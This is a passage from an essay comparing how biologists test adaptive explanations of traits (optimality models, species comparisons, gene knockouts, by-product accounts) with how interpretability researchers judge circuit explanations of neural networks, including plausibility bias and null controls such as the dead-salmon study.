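To test whether selection is sufficient to explain a trait, Orzack and Sober start with an optimality model, which calculates the trait that would give organisms the most offspring if selection were the only force. They call the model "censored" because it leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic obstacles. The biologist compares its predictions with measurements, and with the predictions of a model that includes some of the missing causes. If the censored model fits the measurements to within sampling error, adding the other causes can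 explain little more. If only the fuller model fits, selection was not sufficient.

A model's predictions have to match the data in size as well as direction. Theory predicts that some parasitic wasps should have more daughters than sons, and biologists often count any excess of daughters as a success. But if a model predicts 20% sons, broods with 45% sons match only the predicted direction. This is evidence that selection was important, but not that it was sufficient to explain the sex ratio. Judging the fit by eye doesn't help much either. In the same wasp data, Thornhill and Alcock saw "incredible precision", while Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter". Trivers also praised the fit, but the accompanying graph omitted some of the worst-fitting points.

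Biologists need to check individuals as well as the population average, because an average can hide what individuals do. Female digger wasps either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Suppose the best strategy is for each female to dig 60% of the time. If 60% of females always dug and the rest always entered, the population average would match that figure, but no female would be following the best strategy. Brockmann and Dawkins therefore used the lifetime records of individual females. In New Hampshire, the overall mix of digging and entering did not differ significantly from the model's prediction ($\chi^2 = 0.608$ with one degree of freedom), and the females did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was a sufficient explanation there, but the model failed for a population in Michigan. The New Hampshire result is also uncertain,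 because each female makes only about a dozen of these choices in her life, so moderate differences between females would be hard to detect. Orzack and Sober warn that having too few observations biases the test towards optimality.

The results were different for another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*. Orzack and his co-workers measured sex ratios in 12 strains, each bred from a single wild female. The models correctly predicted the trend for most strains but not the actual ratios, and they fitted some strains much better than others. Selection was evidently important, but something else, probably the genetics of the trait, kept the wasps from reaching the optimal ratio.

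Orzack and Sober examined hundreds of published tests, and only these two sets of studies had both the numerical comparison and the data on individuals. Orzack and Sober proposed that biologists do 40 or 50 more, and suggested that if 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, adaptationism would be correct as a general claim about nature. Zhang (2022) replies that supporters of such a survey have yet to show why anyone needs it.

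Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment first published in 1996, argue that Orzack and Sober's thesis is badly posed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that whether a trait is optimal is a separate question from how important selection was, so biologists shouldn't use optimality models to measure selection's importance. Orzack and Sober's own paper gives this objection some support. They acknowledge that selection can be the only force at work where no optimum exists, and in those cases an optimality model's failure would not be evidence against selection. The objection is weaker for the New Hampshire wasps, where the model made a specific prediction that could have failed. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom intend the strong claim. They usually want the model to represent selection's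 part in the outcome accurately, whatever else contributed.

A model with more causes has more numbers to adjust, so it will usually fit existing data better even if the extra causes are imaginary. A selection-only model may also make wrong predictions because it has the animal's circumstances wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes work by Herre, Machado and West on fig wasps, whose sex ratios usually follow the predicted trend but rarely match the predicted numbers. They argue that nobody can interpret that result without also testing the model's assumptions.

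A perfect fit doesn't rule out a rival model that predicts the same data. Gillespie showed in 1977 that a model with selection and a model without it can predict exactly the same distribution of gene variants. A good fit to that kind of data is therefore no reason to prefer the selection model.

### Comparing related species

Fish, whales, squid and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies and fins separately. When distant lineages evolve the same form under the same conditions, chance is a poor explanation. Harcourt's comparison of testes across primates was evidence of this type.

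Counting each species as a separate case can be misleading. Suppose ten species live in water and have webbed feet, while ten of their relatives live on land and don't. If all ten swimmers inherited both the webbing and the habitat from one ancestor, webbing evolved only once, so the twenty species are not twenty independent cases. Any other trait they inherited from that ancestor, such as a brown coat, would match the habitat just as well.

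Biologists place species on a family tree and count how many times a trait arose. For measured traits such as weight, Joseph Felsenstein proposed in 1985 comparing differences between closely related branches. In the simplest case, a biologist takes pairs of sister species and checks whether the species with more of one trait also has more of the other. The differences within each pair arose after its two species split from their common ancestor, so each pair provides separate evidence.

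A family tree also shows the order of events. If thick fur evolved as an adaptation to cold, it should not have appeared long before the animals reached cold places. An adaptive claim fails the comparative test if the trait appeared too early, or if the association disappears when the biologist counts independent origins instead of species. Passing the test rules out simple inheritance from a shared ancestor as the explanation for the association.

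A pattern across species can be consistent with natural selection and still result from limits on how animals can grow. Olson and Arroyo-Santos, in *How to Study Adaptation and Why to Do It That Way*, consider a graph of two body measurements on which all known species lie close to one line. The empty regions might represent bodies that selection eliminated, or bodies that no embryo can develop into. The graph looks the same in either case, but breeding experiments could distinguish the two. If breeders can produce the missing forms and those forms perform badly, selection is the better explanation.

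### The giraffe's neck

In the usual story, giraffes have long necks because their longer-necked ancestors could reach more leaves. Gould called it the "canonical just-so story". People support it by pointing out that giraffes have long necks and eat from tall trees, but that is the observation they set out to explain.

Olson and Arroyo-Santos mention two alternatives to the explanation that giraffes evolved long necks to feed high. Males use their necks in fights over females, so longer-necked males may have won more mates. If selection for long necks in males also lengthened females' necks through shared development, the females' long necks may be a by-product. Giraffes today both feed high and fight with their necks, so observing either behaviour doesn't show why long necks evolved.

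Olson and Arroyo-Santos recommend combining comparisons across species with two other kinds of evidence. One comes from differences between individuals in a living population. Travers and colleagues (2003) measured the nectar spur, a curved tube at the back of the jewelweed flower. More curved parents tended to have more curved offspring, and hummingbirds stayed longer at flowers with more curved spurs and carried away more pollen. The trait therefore varied, offspring inherited the variation, and the variation affected reproduction. Without all three, the spur's curvature could not have been under selection for pollination in that population.

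The other kind of evidence comes from physics or engineering. A swimming fish has high water pressure on its snout and low pressure along its flanks, and either could distort an eye. A biologist who knew only this would predict that the eye sits between the two regions, where the pressure is close to neutral, and it does. An eye in the middle of the high-pressure region would have counted against the idea that undistorted vision determined its position.

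A study of individual giraffes could test whether long necks evolved for feeding or for fighting. If feeding was the cause, longer-necked animals of both sexes should survive better when leaves are scarce, whereas if fighting was the cause, longer-necked males should mate with more females. Females' long necks could be a by-product of selection on males only if neck length is hard to change in one sex alone, so finding that long-necked fathers often had short-necked daughters would count against that explanation. An engineering model could compare the extra food that a longer neck brings with the energy needed to pump blood up it.

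None of this would show why the neck grew long in ancestral giraffes. Even if longer-necked giraffes survived droughts better today, the neck might have grown long through fighting and become useful for feeding afterwards. Olson and Arroyo-Santos concede that every adaptive explanation assumes something about ancestors that nobody observed, and that biologists accept the assumption because it would explain the evidence so well. They call this reasoning "loopy" but legitimate. That seems right for fins, where comparisons, heritable variation in goldfish and the physics of water all support the same explanation, though any of them could have contradicted it. When the only evidence is a long neck, the same reasoning supports all three stories.

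### From gene to trait to survival

Biologists can often identify a gene variant that changes a useful-looking trait. They can also look for traces of past selection in DNA, because a variant that spreads quickly carries its neighbouring DNA along and leaves unusually little variation nearby. But even when a variant affects a trait and bears these traces, that does not necessarily show that it is an adaptation for that trait.

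A gene variant can affect a trait and show signs of selection without having been selected for that effect. Selection may have favoured the variant for another of its effects, or favoured a neighbouring gene instead. Changes in population size and structure can also leave similar signs without any selection.

Dark coats became rarer among Soay sheep, even though dark sheep tend to be large and large sheep tend to do well. The sensible inference that dark coats would spread was wrong because the coat-colour gene lies close to other DNA that affects size and fitness in opposite directions. Sheep with two dark copies of the gene have lower fitness than sheep with one, though the two look identical.

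Threespine sticklebacks that moved from the sea into fresh water repeatedly lost most of their armour plates, through the same version of a gene called *Eda*. When biologists put marine fish into freshwater ponds, selection favoured the low-armour version among older fish, as expected. Among juveniles, selection acted against that version about as strongly, with selection coefficients near 0.5 in both cases (roughly a halving of fitness for the disfavoured version). Selection against the low-armour version began before the plates had finished forming, so the gene must do something else that matters to a young fish, which an explanation based only on armour would have missed.

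To call a variant adaptive, a biologist needs to show that it changes a trait, that the trait affects survival or reproduction, and that the variant becomes more or less common as a result. An experiment on deer mice tested all three of these claims.

Deer mice in the Sand Hills of Nebraska are paler than those on the darker soil nearby. Biologists had traced the difference to a pigment gene, *Agouti*, and found signs of recent selection on it. In an earlier experiment, owls had attacked poorly camouflaged mice more often on both light and dark ground. Camouflage was therefore a very plausible explanation, but nobody had observed it changing the frequency of the gene's variants.

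In *Linking a mutation to survival in wild mice*, Barrett, Laurent and colleagues (2019) set out to test whether a mutation affected survival. They used eight outdoor enclosures, each 80 feet by 80 feet, four on dark soil and four on light. Six were to hold 75 to 100 wild mice each (PBS, *Seeing 'evolution in real time'*). The researchers then tracked which mice survived.

Selection favoured darker mice on dark soil and paler mice on light soil, repeatedly across enclosures. Variants of *Agouti* changed in frequency along with coat colour. Using both soils was the important part of the design, because if pale mice were simply healthier, they would have survived better on both.

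This still left open whether the gene caused the colour or merely accompanied it. The researchers picked one mutation associated with survival, a deletion that removes a single amino acid from the agouti protein, and engineered it into laboratory mice. They report in *Evolution In Action*, published in Science Trends, that these mice had lighter coats, with much less yellow-brown pigment. The altered protein interacted less with attractin, a receptor on pigment-producing cells. If the engineered mice had kept their normal colour, the deletion could not have caused the paler coats. In the Nebraska enclosures, the deletion had become rarer on dark soil, as the camouflage account predicted.

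This is about as good as evidence for an adaptive claim gets, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change in the deletion's frequency came from the deletion itself and how much from variants inherited alongside it. Engineered laboratory mice showed the deletion's effect on colour, while the mice in the outdoor survival test were wild and differed in many other genes. Releasing wild mice that differed only in the deletion would show how much the deletion itself contributed.

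### Removing a gene and putting it back

Microbiologists can close that gap more easily, because they can disable one gene in a bacterium, restore it, and test the same strain at each stage. In 1988 Stanley Falkow set out conditions for saying that a gene helps a bacterium cause disease. He modelled them on Robert Koch's nineteenth-century rules for showing that a microbe causes a disease, so they are known as the molecular Koch's postulates:

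1. **Association.** Strains that cause the disease have the suspected trait or gene, and harmless relatives generally don't. Finding it throughout the harmless strains would count against the claim.
2. **Loss on inactivation.** Disabling the gene makes the bacterium measurably less able to cause disease. If nothing changes, the gene may only accompany the real cause.
3. **Return on restoration.** Putting back a working copy restores the ability.

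Researchers restore the gene because disabling it can do other damage. Bacterial cells often read neighboring genes together, so breaking one may silence the next, and the procedure can also cause an accidental mutation elsewhere. If a working copy of the gene doesn't restore the bacterium's ability to cause disease, the researcher has probably identified the wrong gene. Finding no loss after disabling a gene is less conclusive, since another gene may take over, as the Backup Name Movers did when Wang and colleagues ablated the original three heads.

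A gene that meets all three conditions helps cause disease, but selection may have favoured it for another reason. *Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, normally lives inside freshwater amoebae. Many of the genes that let it multiply there also let it multiply in human immune cells. Disabling one of these genes can prevent the disease, and restoring it can bring the disease back. But people almost never pass the infection on, so the bacterium gains little from harming them. Selection most likely favoured these genes because they help the bacterium multiply in amoebae, which removing and restoring them in human cells would not reveal.

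### Telling a target of selection from a by-product

Biologists may know that selection acted on a gene that affects two traits, but not which trait it favoured. The other trait may have changed only because the same gene affects both. To tell which trait was favoured, biologists can find out what mutations in the gene usually do.

A researcher studying a gene that affects both leg length and toe width in a lizard might make many different mutations in it and find that, of 100 that lengthen the legs, 98 also widen the toes and 2 narrow them. If a wild population has evolved long legs and wide toes, the wide toes need not have been useful, because selection for long legs would have produced them anyway. But if it has evolved long legs and narrow toes, selection on leg length alone is an unlikely explanation, because only 2 of the 100 mutations produce that combination. That would be good evidence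 that narrow toes were themselves an advantage.

If mutations rarely produce an outcome, that counts against the by-product account. A common outcome fits both accounts, because selection may also favour what mutations easily produce. The method needs traits that depend on one or a few genes, and the mutations must have much the same effects now as when the trait evolved. Its advantage is that biologists can derive a separate prediction from the by-product account, which measurements can contradict.

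### Questions that exclude the answer "nothing"

A biologist will test whether a trait is a by-product only if that counts as a possible answer to the question being asked. Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, argues that "What is the function of this trait?" excludes that answer. The permitted answers are that the function is F, G, or H, and when one fails, the biologist looks for another. Lloyd prefers to ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait. The possible answers then include both "it has function F" and "it comes from selection on the other sex".

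Lloyd's main example is the female orgasm. In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that it is a by-product of selection on the male orgasm, because embryos of both sexes start from the same body plan and share the tissues involved. Lloyd holds that this account has the best support, citing the shared nerves, muscles and erectile tissue, their presence in other primates, and 35 studies covering 141,229 women. The number of women studied does not itself favour the by-product account, and some adaptive accounts are also compatible with shared tissue. Lloyd's point about method does not depend on whether the by-product account is correct.

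Symons's by-product account names a cause, selection on males together with shared development, and evidence can support or undermine it directly. Several researchers nevertheless treated it as though no evidence could support it. David Barash, who carried out the bluebird experiment, listed it as the "null hypothesis", the result left after a search finds nothing. Treating it that way means trying all the adaptive accounts first, as Mayr advised.

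A researcher may ask "Does this trait have a function?" but in practice accept only a yes. Lloyd therefore judges a research programme by which answers its researchers seriously consider, not by how they word the question.

Bausman (2022), in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, thinks this criticism is too hard on biologists who look for selection first. He compares them with ecologists who study which species live together. Some of these ecologists start by assuming that competition between species explains the pattern, and others start by assuming that it doesn't. When either model fits badly, they can add the causes they left out. Bausman thinks starting with one cause is harmless if the others are considered later. Lloyd would reply that biologists who assume adaptation seldom consider the other causes, because nothing tells them when to stop looking for a function.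 They disagree partly about how biologists behave, and a biologist can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand which result would end the search.

Almost nobody still looks for a function in male nipples. They have no known role in a male mammal's reproduction, and there is evidence for another explanation of why males have them. Nipples are useful in females, and embryos of both sexes begin with the same body plan before hormones make them differ.

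## Where human judgement enters a circuit explanation

Circuit researchers pick a behaviour to explain, divide the network into parts, name the parts, decide what would end the search, and later choose what to publish. Each time, they select one option from many, relying partly on their own sense of what is reasonable. Some of these choices make a false explanation more likely, while others only limit how far a true one applies.

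### Choosing the task and the parts

Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it looked easy to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar choice in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark, and measured circuit size across these tasks. But they interpreted circuits by hand for only three, "chosen for their apparent simplicity".

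An explanation of an easy task can still be correct, but choosing an easy task limits what anyone can conclude about other behaviours. If researchers pick three circuits out of 20 because those three look simple, finding that they are simple is weak evidence about the other 17.

Researchers often divide a network into parts explicitly chosen to be easy to understand. The AI company Anthropic (2023) rejected the single neuron as a "natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The researcher sets the length of the list and how sparingly the autoencoder uses it, so the parts depend on those settings as well as on the network. Gao and colleagues warn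 that the resulting circuits may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure a change in neurons.

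The 90% figure also depends on judgement. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one function depends on how much weight the researcher gives weak activity and how broadly they define a function. Cammarata admits this but kept the number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. The output seems the better standard for a circuit, because it is all that later components receive. By that standard, neurons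 contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested whether readable neurons are useful. They chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Badly misread neurons would probably have made poor detectors, so these results support the readings in a way that a reader's impression can't.

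A circuit may have too many neurons for a person to follow at once, even if each one is readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

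### Naming a part

Once researchers have a list of parts, they have to say what each one does. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether a neuron fired on all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether intervening on the neuron affected the model's use of the concept described. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

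Automated descriptions have improved since then. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons before describing them, and then gave the descriptions to a judge model. Using only a description, the judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A description that is too broad could pass this test. If a neuron fires only for ski resorts in Colorado, a judge given the description "Colorado" could still pick out its passages, because random text seldom mentions the state.

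In one of two harder tests, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, text written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A good description of when a neuron fires can still leave out what it contributes. For example, an earlier automated description of the "John" neuron didn't mention John.

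Two names for a neuron can also fit the same evidence and lead to opposite conclusions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine word "el". If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a harmful bias. If it detects men, the model is only following Spanish grammar. The training text can't settle which name is right, but testing the model on a sentence about a male nurse could.

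Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a broader complaint in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, which Lee and colleagues take up. Much of the research that Leavitt and Morcos criticised built intuitions, for instance with heatmaps of where a model attends, without stating a hypothesis that a test could contradict. Lee and colleagues think causal and mechanistic work does better, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

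Wang and colleagues named some heads "Name Movers" and tested the copying that this name implies. They called others "Backup" heads, but that name also suggests a purpose, which they couldn't test with ablations.

### Deciding to stop and choosing what to publish

Adding parts to a circuit can often make it more accurate, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Gao and colleagues set a target loss on the tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that reached it. This is a good rule because it doesn't depend on whether the circuit makes sense to anyone. The later work by hand had no such rule and took about a researcher-day per circuit. It included removing leftover parts and, in a few cases, merging parts that seemed redundant. The researchers warn that merging can hide superposition, though they thought it harmless here.

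Without a rule for when to stop investigating, researchers are tempted to stop once the story makes sense. A researcher who gets a puzzling result checks the code, tries another corrupted prompt and looks for a missing head. One who gets the expected result is more likely to write it up. Researchers who work this way will catch errors that produce nonsense but miss many that produce plausible results.

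Reasonable people can also disagree about how to analyse data. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that groups of neuroscientists studied the same question with the same brain-imaging data and reached different results. They also note that several interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for untrained networks.

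Readers usually see the examples that came out well. This isn't dishonest. Gao and colleagues, for example, labelled some of their illustrations "cherry-picked" and released the circuits and weights for others to inspect. But a single good example can have a lot of influence, as the history of superposition shows.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature where it would interfere with little else, so that later neurons could recover it. Their example introduced many researchers to superposition. According to Cammarata, who never saw another, it was the only such circuit they showed. Cammarata now calls their interpretation a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from those dog neurons, and knows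 of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The original account explained a puzzling pattern by giving it a purpose, and the researchers could have tested it by checking what later neurons did with the pattern. Doubts about that account don't refute superposition in general, since researchers have also produced it in small artificial networks. Cammarata's alternative is that neurons extend their existing uses to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This story is also appealing, but it has better support than the original because Cammarata watched neurons change during training.

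### Why people accept explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using people's ratings of an explanation to judge whether it is faithful, since raters who could already tell how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

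*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match, so that the values it gives for each layer are close to the model's own. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% measures behavioural faithfulness. Their finding that the heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence, rather than a name, concerns an intermediate step.

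Psychologists have studied what makes an explanation convincing apart from its truth. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some explanations also included a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. Everyone preferred the good explanations, but members of the public and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant remark, especially when the explanation was bad. The remark did not make explanations more satisfying to neuroscience experts.

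Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that people preferred explanations in several sciences, not only neuroscience, when these included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science. Circuit explanations always describe a behaviour in terms of smaller parts, so a detail such as "head 9.9 attends to Mary" may make a weak account feel deeper than it is. Experts on circuits might resist this, as neuroscientists resisted irrelevant neuroscience. However, neuroscientists could compare the irrelevant information with a large body of knowledge about brain regions, and no such knowledge exists for most heads in most models.

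People also tend to favour explanations with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked people to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two diseases could each cause one. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, while each of the others independently affects 1 in 20. About 1 alien in 400 then has both of the common diseases, so the two-disease explanation is two and a half times as likely. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence that two diseases were more likely before they chose that explanation. Those who chose the single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common it was.

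The preference for simpler explanations could easily carry over to neural networks, although the participants weren't judging them. Wang and colleagues found three heads that move the name and eight backups, but an explanation with only one head would be simpler.

### When plausibility misleads

Preferring plausible explanations isn't always a mistake. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a researcher's candidate explanations are true, and the researcher keeps only the plausible ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a true explanation seems plausible, and $b$ the chance that a false one does. The share of true explanations among those kept is

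$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by $a/b$. It therefore raises the share of true explanations when $a > b$, and lowers it when true explanations are less likely than false ones to seem plausible ($a < b$).

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 100 are true, and keeps the ones that seem plausible. If 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones seem plausible, the researcher keeps 80 true and 360 false explanations, so 18% of those kept are true. If only 30% of the true ones seem plausible, the researcher keeps 30 true and 360 false, and the share falls to 8%, below the 10% expected from picking at random.

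The last column of the table adds a test that 80% of true explanations and 10% of false ones pass. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Filter | True kept | False kept | Share true | Share true after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 47% |
| Keeps 80% of true, 40% of false | 80 | 360 | 18% | 64% |
| Keeps 30% of true, 40% of false | 30 | 360 | 8% | 40% |

The test does far more good than the helpful filter and largely makes up for the harmful one, but it can't recover the 70 true explanations that the harmful filter removed.

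The real values of $a$ and $b$ for circuit explanations are unknown. Experience should raise $a$, because someone who has studied many attention heads knows that copying and detecting repeats are common. But $b$ is probably high as well, because people came up with the false explanations, and people mostly think of things that sound reasonable to them. Nothing in training favours mechanisms that people would think of. For example, the position signal in the indirect-object circuit wasn't the natural guess.

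Repeated attempts weaken a test. If a false story has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent false stories will pass is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If 10% of false stories pass a test, a researcher who tries ten false stories about a head's purpose has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. A reader who is told only about the one that passed will think the risk of a false success was 10%. Keeping the overall risk at 10% would require a test that only about 1% of false stories pass. Similar stories tend to pass or fail together, which would lower the 65% somewhat. This calculation quantifies Gould and Lewontin's complaint about replacing one failed purpose with another. Trying again is harmless if readers know how many attempts there were and the test is strict enough to allow for them.

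### The case for comprehensible explanations

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". By that definition, the work includes setting aside explanations that people can't understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases. They argue that the project of explaining networks is intractable without this principle. They may be right, but they present it as a conjecture, and needing an assumption is not evidence that it is true. Researchers can reasonably work on the assumption while accepting that some searches for an explanation will fail, but they would be mistaken to treat the most comprehensible candidate as true merely because nobody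 has found a better one.

Explanations that are comprehensible because they are simple may also be more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish *values*, which researchers look for in explanations, from *virtues*, which are reliable signs of truth. All else being equal, then, a property is a virtue if true explanations have it more often than false ones, which is the condition $a > b$. The virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success on data not used to form the explanation, and being hard to vary.

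An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{accuracy of } E) - \text{complexity of } E$$

Suppose a circuit explanation fails on some prompts and a researcher adds an exception to cover them. If the exception takes 20 bits to state and improves the fit by 5 bits, the score falls by 15, and the researcher should leave it out. An explanation that is easy to patch whenever it fails will score badly, so the measure penalises the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised. A good score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, because two quite different explanations can each score better than all their close variants.

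Two measures of an explanation's simplicity, the number of things it refers to and the number of bits needed to state it, can disagree. Picking one feature from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, while picking three from a list of 64 takes about 15, so the first is simpler by count and the second is simpler in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that researchers solved several problems with sparse autoencoders by switching from a count to a measure in bits. Lombrozo's participants, by contrast, favoured explanations with the lowest count. So a good argument for simplicity as a guide to truth does not necessarily justify relying on people's sense of which explanations are simple.

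Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs, which judges an explanation by calculation rather than by feeling. The researcher turns the explanation into a computer program that proves the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A good explanation gives a figure close to the true accuracy with little computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative results this way for much larger models.

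A different approach is to change the network so that its true mechanism is easier to understand. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Training rewarded prediction under a limit on the number of nonzero weights and did not use human judgements of how readable the network was. In terms of the filter, such training should raise $a$, because people will be able to follow more of the true explanations.

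The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. When the researchers tested their circuits, the model kept its performance on a task if they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, but did much worse if they removed only the circuit.

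The circuit for closing lists is better evidence, because a natural description of it would have been wrong. The model has to end a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold, rather than counting the brackets as one would expect. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100.

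The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, where a true counter would succeed. The complete model and dense models of similar ability did fail. The researchers also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

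Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the most capable systems. Even in sparse models, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions. In a first attempt to extend their results to a dense model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with a learned translation between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

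## What the same methods report for untrained networks

We should trust a plausible explanation less if false explanations often seem plausible too. The calculation above called this rate $b$. Researchers can't measure $b$ directly on a trained network because they don't know which explanations of it are false. But they can run the same method on an untrained network as a null control. An untrained network has no learned mechanisms, so any that the method seems to find there are false. If the method explains the untrained network just as convincingly, its explanation of the trained one isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.

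### The dead salmon

The best-known null control in brain research used a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the 18-inch fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

A scan consists of small blocks called voxels, and in a living brain each voxel's signal varies with blood flow. Researchers test whether each voxel's signal differs between the task and rest. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests, and if the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three. By this standard, 16 of 8,064 voxels were active, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

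At that threshold, 8,064 tests on pure noise give about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives also tend to clump together and look like a brain region at work. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive at 5%, each voxel would have to meet a threshold of

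$$\frac{0.05}{8064} \approx 0.000006$$

Bonferroni correction is too strict when neighbouring signals overlap, so Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive while accounting for that overlap, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels counted as active. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when they raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

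In the journal version of the salmon study, which has the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. The dead salmon shows that an uncorrected test can come out positive whether or not there is brain activity to find. It doesn't show that the uncorrected results in living people were false, since they do have brain activity.

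### ENCODE and the random genome

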